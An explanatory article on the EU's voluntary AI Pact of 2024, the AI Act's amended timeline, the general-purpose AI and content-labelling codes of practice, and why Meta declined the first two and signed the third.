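# The EU AI Pact of 2024 and Meta's refusals to sign

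## What the AI Pact is and what its signatories pledged

The AI Pact is a set of voluntary pledges on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, announced the first signatories at a meeting with company representatives in Brussels on 25 September 2024. More than a hundred companies had signed, according to the Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), from multinationals to small European firms, in fields including banking and aeronautics. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not sign. Each signatory promised to start preparing for the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, before the law required it to. Three pledges were mandatory for signatories, and more than half of the companies added others from an optional list. The Pact remains open for signature, and the Commission now counts more than 230 signatories.

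### The AI Act and the gap before it applies

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, whose mistakes or biases can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. Examples include systems that sort job applications, score exams, decide who gets a loan or guide a surgical robot. Companies may sell and use these systems only under strict conditions. The third level requires openness, for instance telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, minimal or no risk.

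A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, a bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer, and one that writes its own is both a provider and a deployer. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. It distinguishes the model from the product. For example, GPT is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on it.

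The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but companies have to comply with each part only from the date it starts to apply. EU lawmakers moved some of those dates in July 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans; AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but with a softer literacy duty |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
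| Transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with four more months for marking the output of generative systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the delay occurred because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that should supervise them. The Pact's pledges run until the matching parts of the Act apply, so the first signatories, who had promised to cover a gap of about 22 months for high-risk uses like recruitment, now faced a gap of 38 months.

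### From Breton's announcement to the final text

On 24 May 2023, while the AI Act was still being negotiated, Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and announced that they would work on a voluntary pact with all AI developers. ChatGPT had been public for about six months, and the Act might need up to three more years to apply in full. According to Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*, Breton argued that Europe could not wait that long. He told a committee of the European Parliament that companies could follow the "broad outlines" of the Act early, and mentioned labelling as a place to start.

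The Commission presented the Pact at the European AI Alliance Assembly in November 2023 (covered in Access Partnership's *European Commission unveils AI Pact*, 2023) and invited organisations to register their interest. Under this first outline, set out in the Commission's *AI Pact* call for interest, companies would pledge to work towards compliance and give details of the concrete actions they were taking or planning. More than 550 organisations responded.

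By May 2024 the Pact had its present two-pillar structure. Pillar I is a network in which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that runs the Pact, holds webinars and members share experience. It is open to anyone, from companies to charities and civil servants. Pillar II consists of pledges made only by companies that provide or deploy AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact*, the plan at that point was for these companies to report regularly on their progress.

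Bertuzzi (2024) reported on 8 July, in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules struggles*, that the Commission had postponed its summer workshops on a first draft until the autumn, with no date set. The draft still came out later that month. Organisations had until 21 August to comment, and a workshop was planned for 4 September. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet (2024), for *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law*, that some 700 companies had by then shown interest.

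There is little evidence that the companies that commented on the draft, and would later sign it, weakened the pledges. The European Commission confirms that the final version reflects stakeholders' input but does not list the changes. Privacy World, a law firm's blog, summarised the July draft, and its summary has the same three core commitments as the September text and the same split between developers and deployers. The September text qualifies the promise to map high-risk systems with the words "to the extent feasible", which the July summary lacks, but a lawyer summarising the draft would probably have left such a phrase out anyway. The spokesperson who talked to Kroet also said that the September workshop would discuss a new draft with a broader range of commitments, which suggests that the scope was not narrowed.

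The Pact's expectations for disclosure loosened over ten months rather than one summer. In November 2023 the Commission wanted details of concrete actions, and in May 2024 it wanted regular progress reports. Under the final text, companies have an "opportunity" to describe their plans to the public "in general terms", and they report once, after twelve months. The consultation may or may not have weakened the pledges themselves, but the final Pact asked companies to make less public than the Commission had first outlined.

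### The three core commitments and the optional pledges

The pledge text, which the AI Office (2024) issued in September, runs to about three pages. Every signatory makes the three core commitments:

- to adopt an AI governance strategy, both to foster the uptake of AI in the organisation and to work towards compliance with the Act;
- to map, to the extent feasible, the AI systems that it provides or deploys in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk;
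- to promote awareness and AI literacy among staff and others who handle AI systems for it, taking into account their training and the people whom the systems affect.

All three commitments concern a company's internal practices. A signatory can meet them without changing a product or telling customers anything. Half of the governance commitment is a promise to use more AI, which most signatories presumably intended to do anyway.

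The optional pledges deal more directly with AI products. Ten are for organisations that develop AI systems and seven are for those that deploy them. Signatories could "pick and mix", in TechCrunch's words, quoted in ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU’s AI Pact* (2024). Nearly all of these pledges correspond to a duty in the Act.

| Duty in the AI Act | Developers pledge to | Deployers pledge to |
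|---|---|---|
| Managing risks (Articles 9 and 27) | identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; adopt policies to reduce risks | map possible risks to the fundamental rights of people affected |
| Data quality (Article 10) | adopt policies for good training, validation and testing data | – |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | build in logging, so that someone can trace what a system did | – |
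| Information for deployers (Article 13) | explain proper use, capabilities, limits and risks | – |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | take concrete measures for oversight of high-risk systems | take concrete measures for oversight of high-risk systems |
| Informing people about decisions and AI at work (Articles 26 and 86) | – | explain decisions that harm someone's interests; inform workers and their representatives |
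| Disclosing that a person is dealing with AI (Article 50) | design systems so that people know | make sure that people know |
| Marking and labelling content (Article 50) | mark AI output so that software can detect it; give deployers the means to label deepfakes; give them the means to label AI-written text on public matters | label deepfakes; label AI-written text on public matters, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

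Binding duties have mostly replaced the pledges tied to Article 50. The transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes, though the 2026 amendment gave providers of older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The pledges on high-risk systems cover duties that will not become binding before 2 December 2027.

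### What the wording commits a company to

A company that promises "best efforts" is promising to try, so it can fail to deliver and still keep its word. If the promise is in a commercial contract, a court can examine whether the company really tried. The Pact has no equivalent check because, as the European Commission states, its pledges are not legally binding.

The phrase "to the extent feasible" loosens the promise further, and the text leaves the company to judge what is feasible. A developer that chooses the pledge on logging promises to make best efforts to meet it, or to contribute to meeting it. This promise applies where relevant in light of future obligations, to the extent feasible, and when developing "all or certain" AI systems. A developer that added logs to one product and left out twenty could plausibly say that it had kept this promise. "To the extent feasible" applies twice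 to the pledge on reducing risks, because it appears both in the heading over the list and in the pledge itself.

Soft wording is common in binding law too. The Act's original article on AI literacy obliged companies to act "to their best extent". The difference is that an authority can examine whether a company has met a legal duty, whereas the only check in the pledge text is publicity. Signatories agree that the AI Office may publish the list of pledges that they have chosen, and they agree to report on the outcome twelve months later. The AI Office text has no format for the report, no measure of success and no consequence for a company that sends nothing. (The AI Office had received 105 reports by the Pact's first anniversary, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year*.)

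The commitments are hard to break, but they still make a reasonable checklist for complying with the Act. Whittaker, in *EU AI Pact*, a note for clients of the law firm Burges Salmon, points out that they are relevant to companies that never signed, because they are meant to reflect ways of complying with the Act.

### How soon AI literacy became law

Of the three commitments, AI literacy was voluntary for the shortest time. Article 4 of the Act made it a legal duty for providers and deployers from 2 February 2025, 130 days after the first companies signed. Companies that joined after that date pledged less on literacy than the law already required, because the pledge is only to promote it, while Article 4 required measures to ensure "a sufficient level".

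The 2026 amendment closed most of that gap by weakening the legal duty, whose wording is now very close to that of the voluntary pledge. Since 27 July 2026, companies have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but under the new article they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. In the preamble to the European Union regulation, lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and was especially burdensome for smaller ones.

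### Why general-purpose models are missing

A footnote on the first page of the pledge text says signatories should leave general-purpose AI models out of their commitments because codes of practice would mostly deal with the requirements on these models. The Act itself provides for such codes, and two parallel sets of promises on the same duties would have been confusing. The rules on models were also due to apply in August 2025, a year before most of the others. The code followed in July 2025.

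Still, the Pact's final scope is odd given its origins. Breton announced it during the alarm over ChatGPT, and the call for interest of November 2023 gave the spread of generative and general-purpose AI as a reason to hurry. Under the final text, a company such as OpenAI could pledge to mark the images its products generate, or to tell people they are talking to a machine, because those are duties on AI systems. The text included no pledges about the underlying model, such as documenting how it was trained, or addressing copyright in the training data or the large-scale risks that the Act associates with the most capable models.

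### An example: software that screens job applicants

If a private company buys software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, the company is a deployer and the vendor is the provider. The use is almost certainly high-risk, since the European Commission's page lists CV-sorting software as an example.

If the company makes only the core commitments, it draws up a strategy for using AI and later complying with the Act. It lists the CV software as a high-risk system and gives its recruiters some training, ideally on what a ranking means and how it can go wrong. These steps are worth taking, but they don't change how the software ranks applicants.

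The optional pledges would affect applicants, but the company can be a signatory without making any of them. It could commit to identify whose rights the software might harm, such as older applicants or women returning from leave, and to have a person oversee the rankings. It could also commit to explain rejections clearly to applicants when the software prepared or recommended the decision, and to tell staff and their representatives about the software. If a chatbot holds the first interview, the company could commit to tell applicants that they are talking to a chatbot.

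From 2 December 2027 the Act makes much of this compulsory. The company will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. A rejected applicant will have the right to request an explanation. The vendor has heavier duties, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before it sells the product. The pledges go further than the law on fundamental-rights risks. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires a formal assessment of these risks mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary employer does not have to make one, though it could have pledged something similar.

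According to the AI Act's preamble, a vendor that lawfully put a system on the market before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those rules, as long as the design stays unchanged. The Act's transitional rule extends this exemption to companies that use such a system. The Pact's pledges end when the matching rules start to apply, whether or not those rules cover a given product. A CV sorter that a signatory bought in 2025, and that the vendor never redesigned, could therefore drop out of the Pact in December 2027 without coming under the Act's high-risk rules.

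## Who signed in 2024, who did not, and what Meta said

Counts of the first signatories differ slightly because the Commission kept adding names. Stieffatre, in *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, gives 115, and Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* gives 116. IRIA News' *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact* includes a copy of the list from the same week with 125 names. About 700 companies had shown interest beforehand, so fewer than one in five signed at the start.

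### The first signatories

| Type of company | Examples from the early list |
|---|---|
| Large AI and cloud companies | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM |
| Smaller developers of AI models | Aleph Alpha (Germany), Cohere (Canada) |
| Business software and electronics | Adobe, Salesforce, SAP, Samsung, Qualcomm |
| European telecoms operators | Deutsche Telekom, KPN, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, TIM, Vodafone |
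| European industry and energy | Airbus, Porsche, Scania, EnBW, Iberdrola |
| Consultancies and IT services | Accenture, BearingPoint, Infosys, Tata, Wipro |
| Recruitment and staff management | Adecco, Beamery, Workday |
| Biometrics and security | Corsight AI, Idemia, Motorola Solutions |
| Small firms that help others govern AI | Credo AI, Saidot, Trail ML |

Recruiters and makers of biometric systems work in areas that the Act treats as high-risk, so the pledge to map high-risk systems mattered more to them than to most signatories. Credo AI and Saidot sell AI governance software to companies that have to comply with laws like the Act, so a place on the European Commission's list was probably good advertising for them. The Commission mentioned banking in its press release, but the early list contains no well-known bank. The closest are Mastercard and Gjensidige, a Norwegian insurer.

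Signatories said little about their reasons. OpenAI's head of European policy told Kroet in *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* that the Pact's priorities matched the company's mission, and Snap similarly said they matched its values. Ceyhun Pehlivan, a lawyer at Linklaters, said in Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU’s Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* that he expected signatories to gain the trust of customers, investors and regulators, and that companies that stayed out might face peer pressure.

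### The companies that stayed out

Seven prominent companies were missing: Meta, Apple, Anthropic, Mistral, Nvidia, TikTok and X. Meta is the only one with a stated reason on record.

Mistral, a French developer of AI models, gave the firmest answer when its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it would not sign. Bloomberg's article gives no reason. TechCrunch, which ETCentric quotes, pointed out that Mistral had been among the AI Act's fiercest critics. That opposition may explain the refusal, though Mistral did not say so.

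Apple said it was working directly with the EU authorities, according to Neowin's *Apple, Meta refuse to join EU's AI Pact*, which summarises a Politico report. 9to5Mac's *Apple rejects new AI pact in EU* notes that Apple was also talking to regulators about bringing Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to European users. But a company can hold such talks and still sign a pledge, so they are a weak reason for not signing.

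Anthropic, Nvidia, TikTok and X have given no explanation on record for not signing. *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) attributes the absence of X, Meta and Apple to scepticism about the EU's AI laws, but quotes none of them on this. It also wrongly describes the Pact as requiring signatories to ban certain biometric systems. X did have a record of avoiding voluntary schemes. As Twitter, it left the EU's code of practice on disinformation in 2023.

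The journalist Luca Bertuzzi argued more specifically that Anthropic and Mistral did not sign because they mainly supply models and so had little reason to. The Pact's design partly supports this, since it left general-purpose models to a separate code. Anthropic did announce in July 2025 that it intended to sign that code, as CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports.

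But OpenAI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha also develop models, and all three signed. OpenAI is the weakest counterexample, because ChatGPT was already one of the most widely used AI products in the world. Cohere and Aleph Alpha sold mostly to businesses, which makes them more like Anthropic and Mistral. Anthropic and Mistral also had chatbots by then, Claude and Le Chat, and could have pledged to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine.

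The EU AI Office (2024) had also allowed for companies in this position. If a company's place in the supply chain kept it from meeting a commitment itself, it could promise to contribute to meeting it. Companies with no high-risk systems on the market were also welcome. The Pact was of limited use to Anthropic and Mistral for the reasons Bertuzzi gives, but those reasons did not prevent them from signing.

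### Meta's statement and the Commission's reply

Meta answered journalists on Tuesday 24 September 2024, the day before the Commission announced the signatories. The company welcomed "harmonised EU rules" and said it was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time", but added that "we don't rule out our joining the AI Pact at a later stage". *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* (Cuthbertson, 2024) has the fullest version of the statement, which ends with Meta's warning that the EU would miss a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" if people lost sight of AI's potential for European innovation and competition.

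Meta declined to sign for the time being. Some journalists made the decision sound more final. Bloomberg's headline used the word "spurns", and Cuthbertson wrote that Apple and Meta had both "rejected" the Pact. Reuters' *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law* (2024) was much closer to what the company had said. Stieffatre overstated Meta's willingness, reporting that it was "ready to join" later when it had only declined to rule out joining.

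The Commission's response was mild. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier urged all companies to sign and predicted that more would do so over time, but said that "these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions" (quoted in Bustamante). *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI* (Morucci, 2024) reports that the Commission also argued that the Pact would help companies plan work they would have to do anyway.

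Meta might have expected a harsher public response. When Twitter left the disinformation code, Breton tweeted "you can run but you can't hide", and Bloomberg cited the episode as an example of the EU naming and shaming companies that avoid its voluntary schemes. But Breton was no longer a commissioner by the time companies signed the Pact. Gao and Li's *Apple, Meta yet to sign on EU's AI Pact* already calls him the "former" digital commissioner.

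### Why Meta may have stayed out

Meta's explanation that it was concentrating on compliance is not very convincing, because the core commitments are themselves compliance work. A company that wants to obey the Act needs a strategy for doing so and needs to know which of its systems are high-risk, and the legal duty on AI literacy was only months away. Signing would have added little more than publicity and a single report. Google and Microsoft signed even though they had to prepare for the same law.

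But the benefits of signing were small too. Companies faced no penalty for staying out, and journalists and regulators can hold a company to a public promise. Meta's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that the Pact wasn't worth even a modest effort.

Meta was also in a wider dispute with EU regulators. On 19 September, five days before the statement, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed an open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, with the heads of Ericsson, Spotify and SAP and dozens of other executives and researchers. Meta had coordinated the letter, according to Ericsson's *Open Letter*. PYMNTS's *Meta, Ericsson Lead Industry Push for Cohesive AI Rules in Europe* (2024) reports that it appeared as an advertisement in the Financial Times. The signatories warned that Europe would miss out on open models, which anyone can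 download and modify, and multimodal models, which work with images and speech as well as text.

The letter's signatories objected to decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, about which data companies may use to train AI. The letter does not mention the AI Act. Meta had a direct interest, having announced in May 2024 that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It said it had sent more than two billion notifications telling EU users how to opt out. It then halted the plan under pressure from privacy regulators, according to AFP's *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU’s decision-making on AI and data privacy* (2024).

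The same dispute led Meta to withhold some of its Llama models from the EU. In July 2024, Meta told Axios (*Scoop*, 2024) that it would release a multimodal Llama model in the coming months, but not in the EU, and blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* reports that the problem was again how to train on European data under the GDPR, not the AI Act.

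Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024, the same day as the Commission's announcement. Its licence terms include a *Use Policy* that denies people who live in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, the right to use the multimodal models directly, though they may use products that contain them. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same exclusion.

Other companies with similar complaints still signed the Pact. SAP, Criteo and Mirakl were early signatories, although their executives had signed the open letter the week before. Google also signed, although AFP reports that it had held back AI tools in the EU. But none of these companies had organised the letter. Meta had just led a public campaign against European regulators, so joining the Commission's celebration a week later would have been awkward. Meta's statement about the Pact also ended with the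 letter's main warning, that Europe could miss out on AI. The evidence is circumstantial, but Meta's dispute with regulators seems to explain more of its refusal than its stated reason does.

Bloomberg suggested a technical reason for Meta's refusal to sign. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numbers a model learns in training), and people can adapt the models with little control from Meta. That could make it harder for Meta to map the risks.

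The Pact did not require Meta to keep track of everything that people build with Llama, which would have been a serious difficulty. The mapping commitment covers only AI systems that the signatory itself provides or deploys, and the Pact did not cover models like Llama. If a start-up uses Llama to build software that ranks job applicants, the start-up is the provider of that software and would have to include it in its own mapping. Google also publishes the weights of some models, under the name Gemma, and it signed. Meta did not mention Llama in its statement about the Pact.

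### Who has joined since

Regnier was right that more companies would sign. The European Commission's *AI-pakten*, a Swedish version of its page on the Pact, puts the number of signatories at about 200 in April 2025, and the Commission now counts more than 230. Most of the growth therefore came in the first six or seven months. Companies that joined in that period include eBay, the consultancy Capgemini, the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the insurers Allianz and Generali. Later signatories include the Norwegian energy company Equinor, the British Standards Institution, and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras.

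Of the 125 early names on the list, only Chemistree is missing from the 2026 version, and the Commission does not explain why.

None of the seven prominent absentees has joined. BIMeta, which is on the 2026 list, is a different company from Meta. Meta gave timing as its reason for not signing, and that explanation becomes less plausible the longer it stays out. But parts of the Act have since replaced some of the pledges, so Meta has even less to gain from signing now than in 2024.

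## Meta's refusal of the 2025 model code and its signature of the 2026 labelling code

The Pact had left general-purpose AI models to a separate code of practice, which was the next voluntary EU commitment Meta had to decide on. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, this time without leaving open the possibility of joining later. A year later, it signed another code, on marking AI-generated content.

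### The general-purpose AI code

The Commission published the general-purpose AI code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's rules on models started to apply. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the text, and some 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency chapter gives providers a form for documenting their models, and the copyright chapter concerns the copyright policy that the Act requires. Both chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models.

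The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The chapter's lead experts assumed that it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's reprint of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test each model, and hold it back if its risk exceeds that level. They must always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people.

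Most of the duties that the Pact anticipated had not yet taken effect, but the duties that the code covers have applied to every provider of new models since 2 August 2025, whether or not it signs. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Signatories to the code also have less choice than under the Pact, because they can leave out a whole chapter but not individual commitments within it.

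### What signing the code changes in law

A provider may rely on the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act until a harmonised European standard replaces the code. A provider outside the code has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out these rules, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page has the same rule for systemic risk. Signing the code does not demonstrate compliance unless the provider also follows it. The copyright chapter also states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, so a signatory that follows the chapter could still lose a copyright case.

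The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that it mainly checks whether signatories keep to the code. Providers that don't sign must report their own measures and explain why these are enough, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. The Commission therefore still uses the code as a point of comparison for companies that refuse it. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

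The AI Office promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. This promise had little financial value, because the European Commission would not start fining anyone, signatory or not, until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. PPC Land (2026), a news site about advertising, puts Meta's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $56.31 billion. At that rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be nearly $7 billion.

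The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines. That is a natural reading of Article 101, but Article 101 does not guarantee a smaller one.

### Kaplan's statement

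Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, by Kroet, quotes his statement that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he did not name any of them.

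Kaplan also pointed out that 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, had asked the Commission to "stop the clock", as TipRanks reports. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that European companies, including Mistral, wanted the Act delayed by two years and that the Commission declined. This is weak support for Meta's decision, because a company can want more time to comply with a law and still sign a code that helps it comply, as Mistral did. SAP and Airbus had signed the Pact the year before.

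The code's copyright chapter mostly stays close to the law. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rightsholders' refusals to have their works used for data mining. An obvious way to carry out this duty is to use web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not visit, and signatories promise to do so.

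Signatories also promise technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way, even when another company has built the final product. Article 53 doesn't mention model outputs, but a policy for complying with copyright law could reasonably cover them, since reproducing a protected work can infringe copyright. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) criticised the March draft as too restrictive on copyright but agreed that models should not directly reproduce protected content.

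Kaplan had a better case on the safety chapter. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but does not require outside evaluators. The code also requires testing by qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, outside evaluators get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

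When the first draft appeared, The Decoder noted that the Act did not provide for such external audits and touched on the subject only in its preamble. The preamble mentions external testing as an alternative to internal testing. The code therefore goes beyond the Act's articles here, although its defenders could answer that Article 55 requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter implements the Act's duties while going "far beyond current industry practices", which is consistent because a law can require more than companies already do.

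If Kaplan was right about the code's scope, refusing it allowed Meta to leave out the independent evaluators and argue that its own testing satisfied Article 55, though it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

**Legal uncertainty.** The code is clearer than the Act in some places. Article 55 obliges providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, signatories have two days to report an incident if their model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. But the law firm Latham & Watkins argues that the code leaves open the criteria for deciding whether an incident must be reported.

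Other parts are vaguer. Besides robots.txt, signatories must obey other machine-readable opt-outs that rightsholders have widely adopted and that came out of an inclusive discussion process. *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the public-domain campaign group COMMUNIA, welcomed this as a firmer promise than the "best efforts" of earlier drafts. But a company that signed in July 2025 could not have known which opt-outs would qualify.

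The safety chapter also requires companies to divide responsibility for risk among their managers and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret that commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* found that the question of who is responsible for what most needed clarifying. Kaplan was therefore right that parts of the code were unclear, but refusing to sign it was a poor remedy because "alternative adequate means" is vaguer than most of the code.

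The Commission does not seem to have answered Kaplan directly. It maintained that the code would be the benchmark for compliance, and it had already said that companies could leave out chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). If the safety chapter was Meta's main objection, it could have signed the other two chapters.

### The opposite complaint

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, had argued in spring 2025 that technology companies had weakened the code. According to Kroet's article on their report, model developers, including Meta and 14 other American companies, attended special workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Charities, publishers and small firms mostly had to use an online tool to vote for questions and comments with emojis. Regnier, for the Commission, denied that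 anyone had received structural favours and said all participants had the same opportunities.

The groups' evidence of access is stronger than their evidence of influence. COMMUNIA followed the copyright chapter through four versions. The experts dropped a duty to check third-party datasets, after criticism from all kinds of participants, and weakened promises to publish copyright measures, but they strengthened the promise on opt-outs. Meta had better access to the drafting than most participants and still refused to sign the code.

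### xAI and the other signatories

Elon Musk's company xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the code's safety chapter. Shah quotes the company in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* as calling the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". xAI therefore has to demonstrate by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright.

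Kaplan and xAI both complained that the code over-reached, but xAI signed the chapter that includes the measure on independent evaluators, the clearest example of a measure that goes beyond the Act. A company could evidently object to much of the code and still sign part of it. Meta has not publicly explained why it rejected all three chapters.

The first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, had 26 companies plus xAI. It included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic and Mistral, two prominent companies that had stayed out of the Pact. The list later grew to 28, then fell to 21 by September 2026, with xAI still counted separately.

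Eight little-known organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, appear on the European Commission's earlier list of signatories but not on its later one, and one, AI Studio Delta, was added. No large developer left. The Commission gives no reason for the removals. The organisations may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or the Commission may have removed some because the code is meant only for companies that provide general-purpose models or might do so in future.

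### Meta's position since the refusal

Meta was still not on the list in September 2026. It has no seat on the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up in February 2026 to help signatories apply the code consistently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Publishing the weights of its newest models would not free Meta from the rules either. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta claims that its Muse Wonder model matches ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*), so the exemption almost certainly would not apply to it.

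In September 2026, Meta signed a White House commitment on AI safety that includes independent audits, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This makes it less likely that Meta objects to outside evaluation in principle. But the White House commitment is part of a self-regulatory approach, whereas signatories of the European code report to an authority that can fine them.

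### The labelling code

The Commission published the labelling code in June 2026. It covers the duties to mark and label AI-generated content under Article 50 of the Act. Those duties started to apply on 2 August. Section 1 is for providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Section 2 is for deployers who publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest. A company can sign either section but must accept every commitment in it, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* page.

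Section 1 is specific about how providers must mark content. According to PPC Land, signatories:

- attach digitally signed, time-stamped metadata to images, audio and video, and add a watermark that people cannot perceive;
- watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the code acknowledges that this may be unreliable for shorter passages;
- offer a free tool for checking whether their system made something, and delete whatever people submit to it right after the check;
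- make their detection tools work with those of other companies by 2 February 2027.

Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may sometimes charge for the detection tool, but Meta is far too large for that exception.

Meta announced its signature on Tuesday, 28 July 2026, in a post by its head of European public policy, Markus Reinisch. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* says that Meta had confirmed the decision earlier that week. This was probably on Monday, the last day to join the Commission's first list.

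Reinisch presented the signature as a continuation of Meta's own work. Meta had announced its approach to labelling AI content in February 2024 and introduced "Made with AI" labels on images, video and audio that April. More recently it had released a research demo of a tool for detecting images made with Meta AI. Reinisch warned that a growing number of different labels risked "overwhelming people" and making regulation more complex for providers. Google had signed four days earlier with a similar warning about complexity.

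Meta signed only Section 1, according to the European Commission's list of November 2026, which has 266 signatories. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral did the same, so this was normal for a large developer. But it leaves a gap in advertising, where more than eight million advertisers use Meta's AI tools. Meta has promised to add the hidden marks, but an advertiser who makes a deepfake with the tools is the deployer and remains responsible for the visible label.

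### Why Meta may have signed this code

The Pact had already included looser pledges on marking and labelling, which Meta did not take up in 2024.

| | Pact pledges on marking, 2024 | Labelling code, Section 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Mark output so that software can detect it, to the extent feasible | Particular techniques, a free detection tool and a deadline for making tools work together |
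| Choice | Optional, but only for companies that also make the three core commitments | All of Section 1, and nothing on other subjects |
| Legal duty | Almost two years away | Days away when Meta signed |
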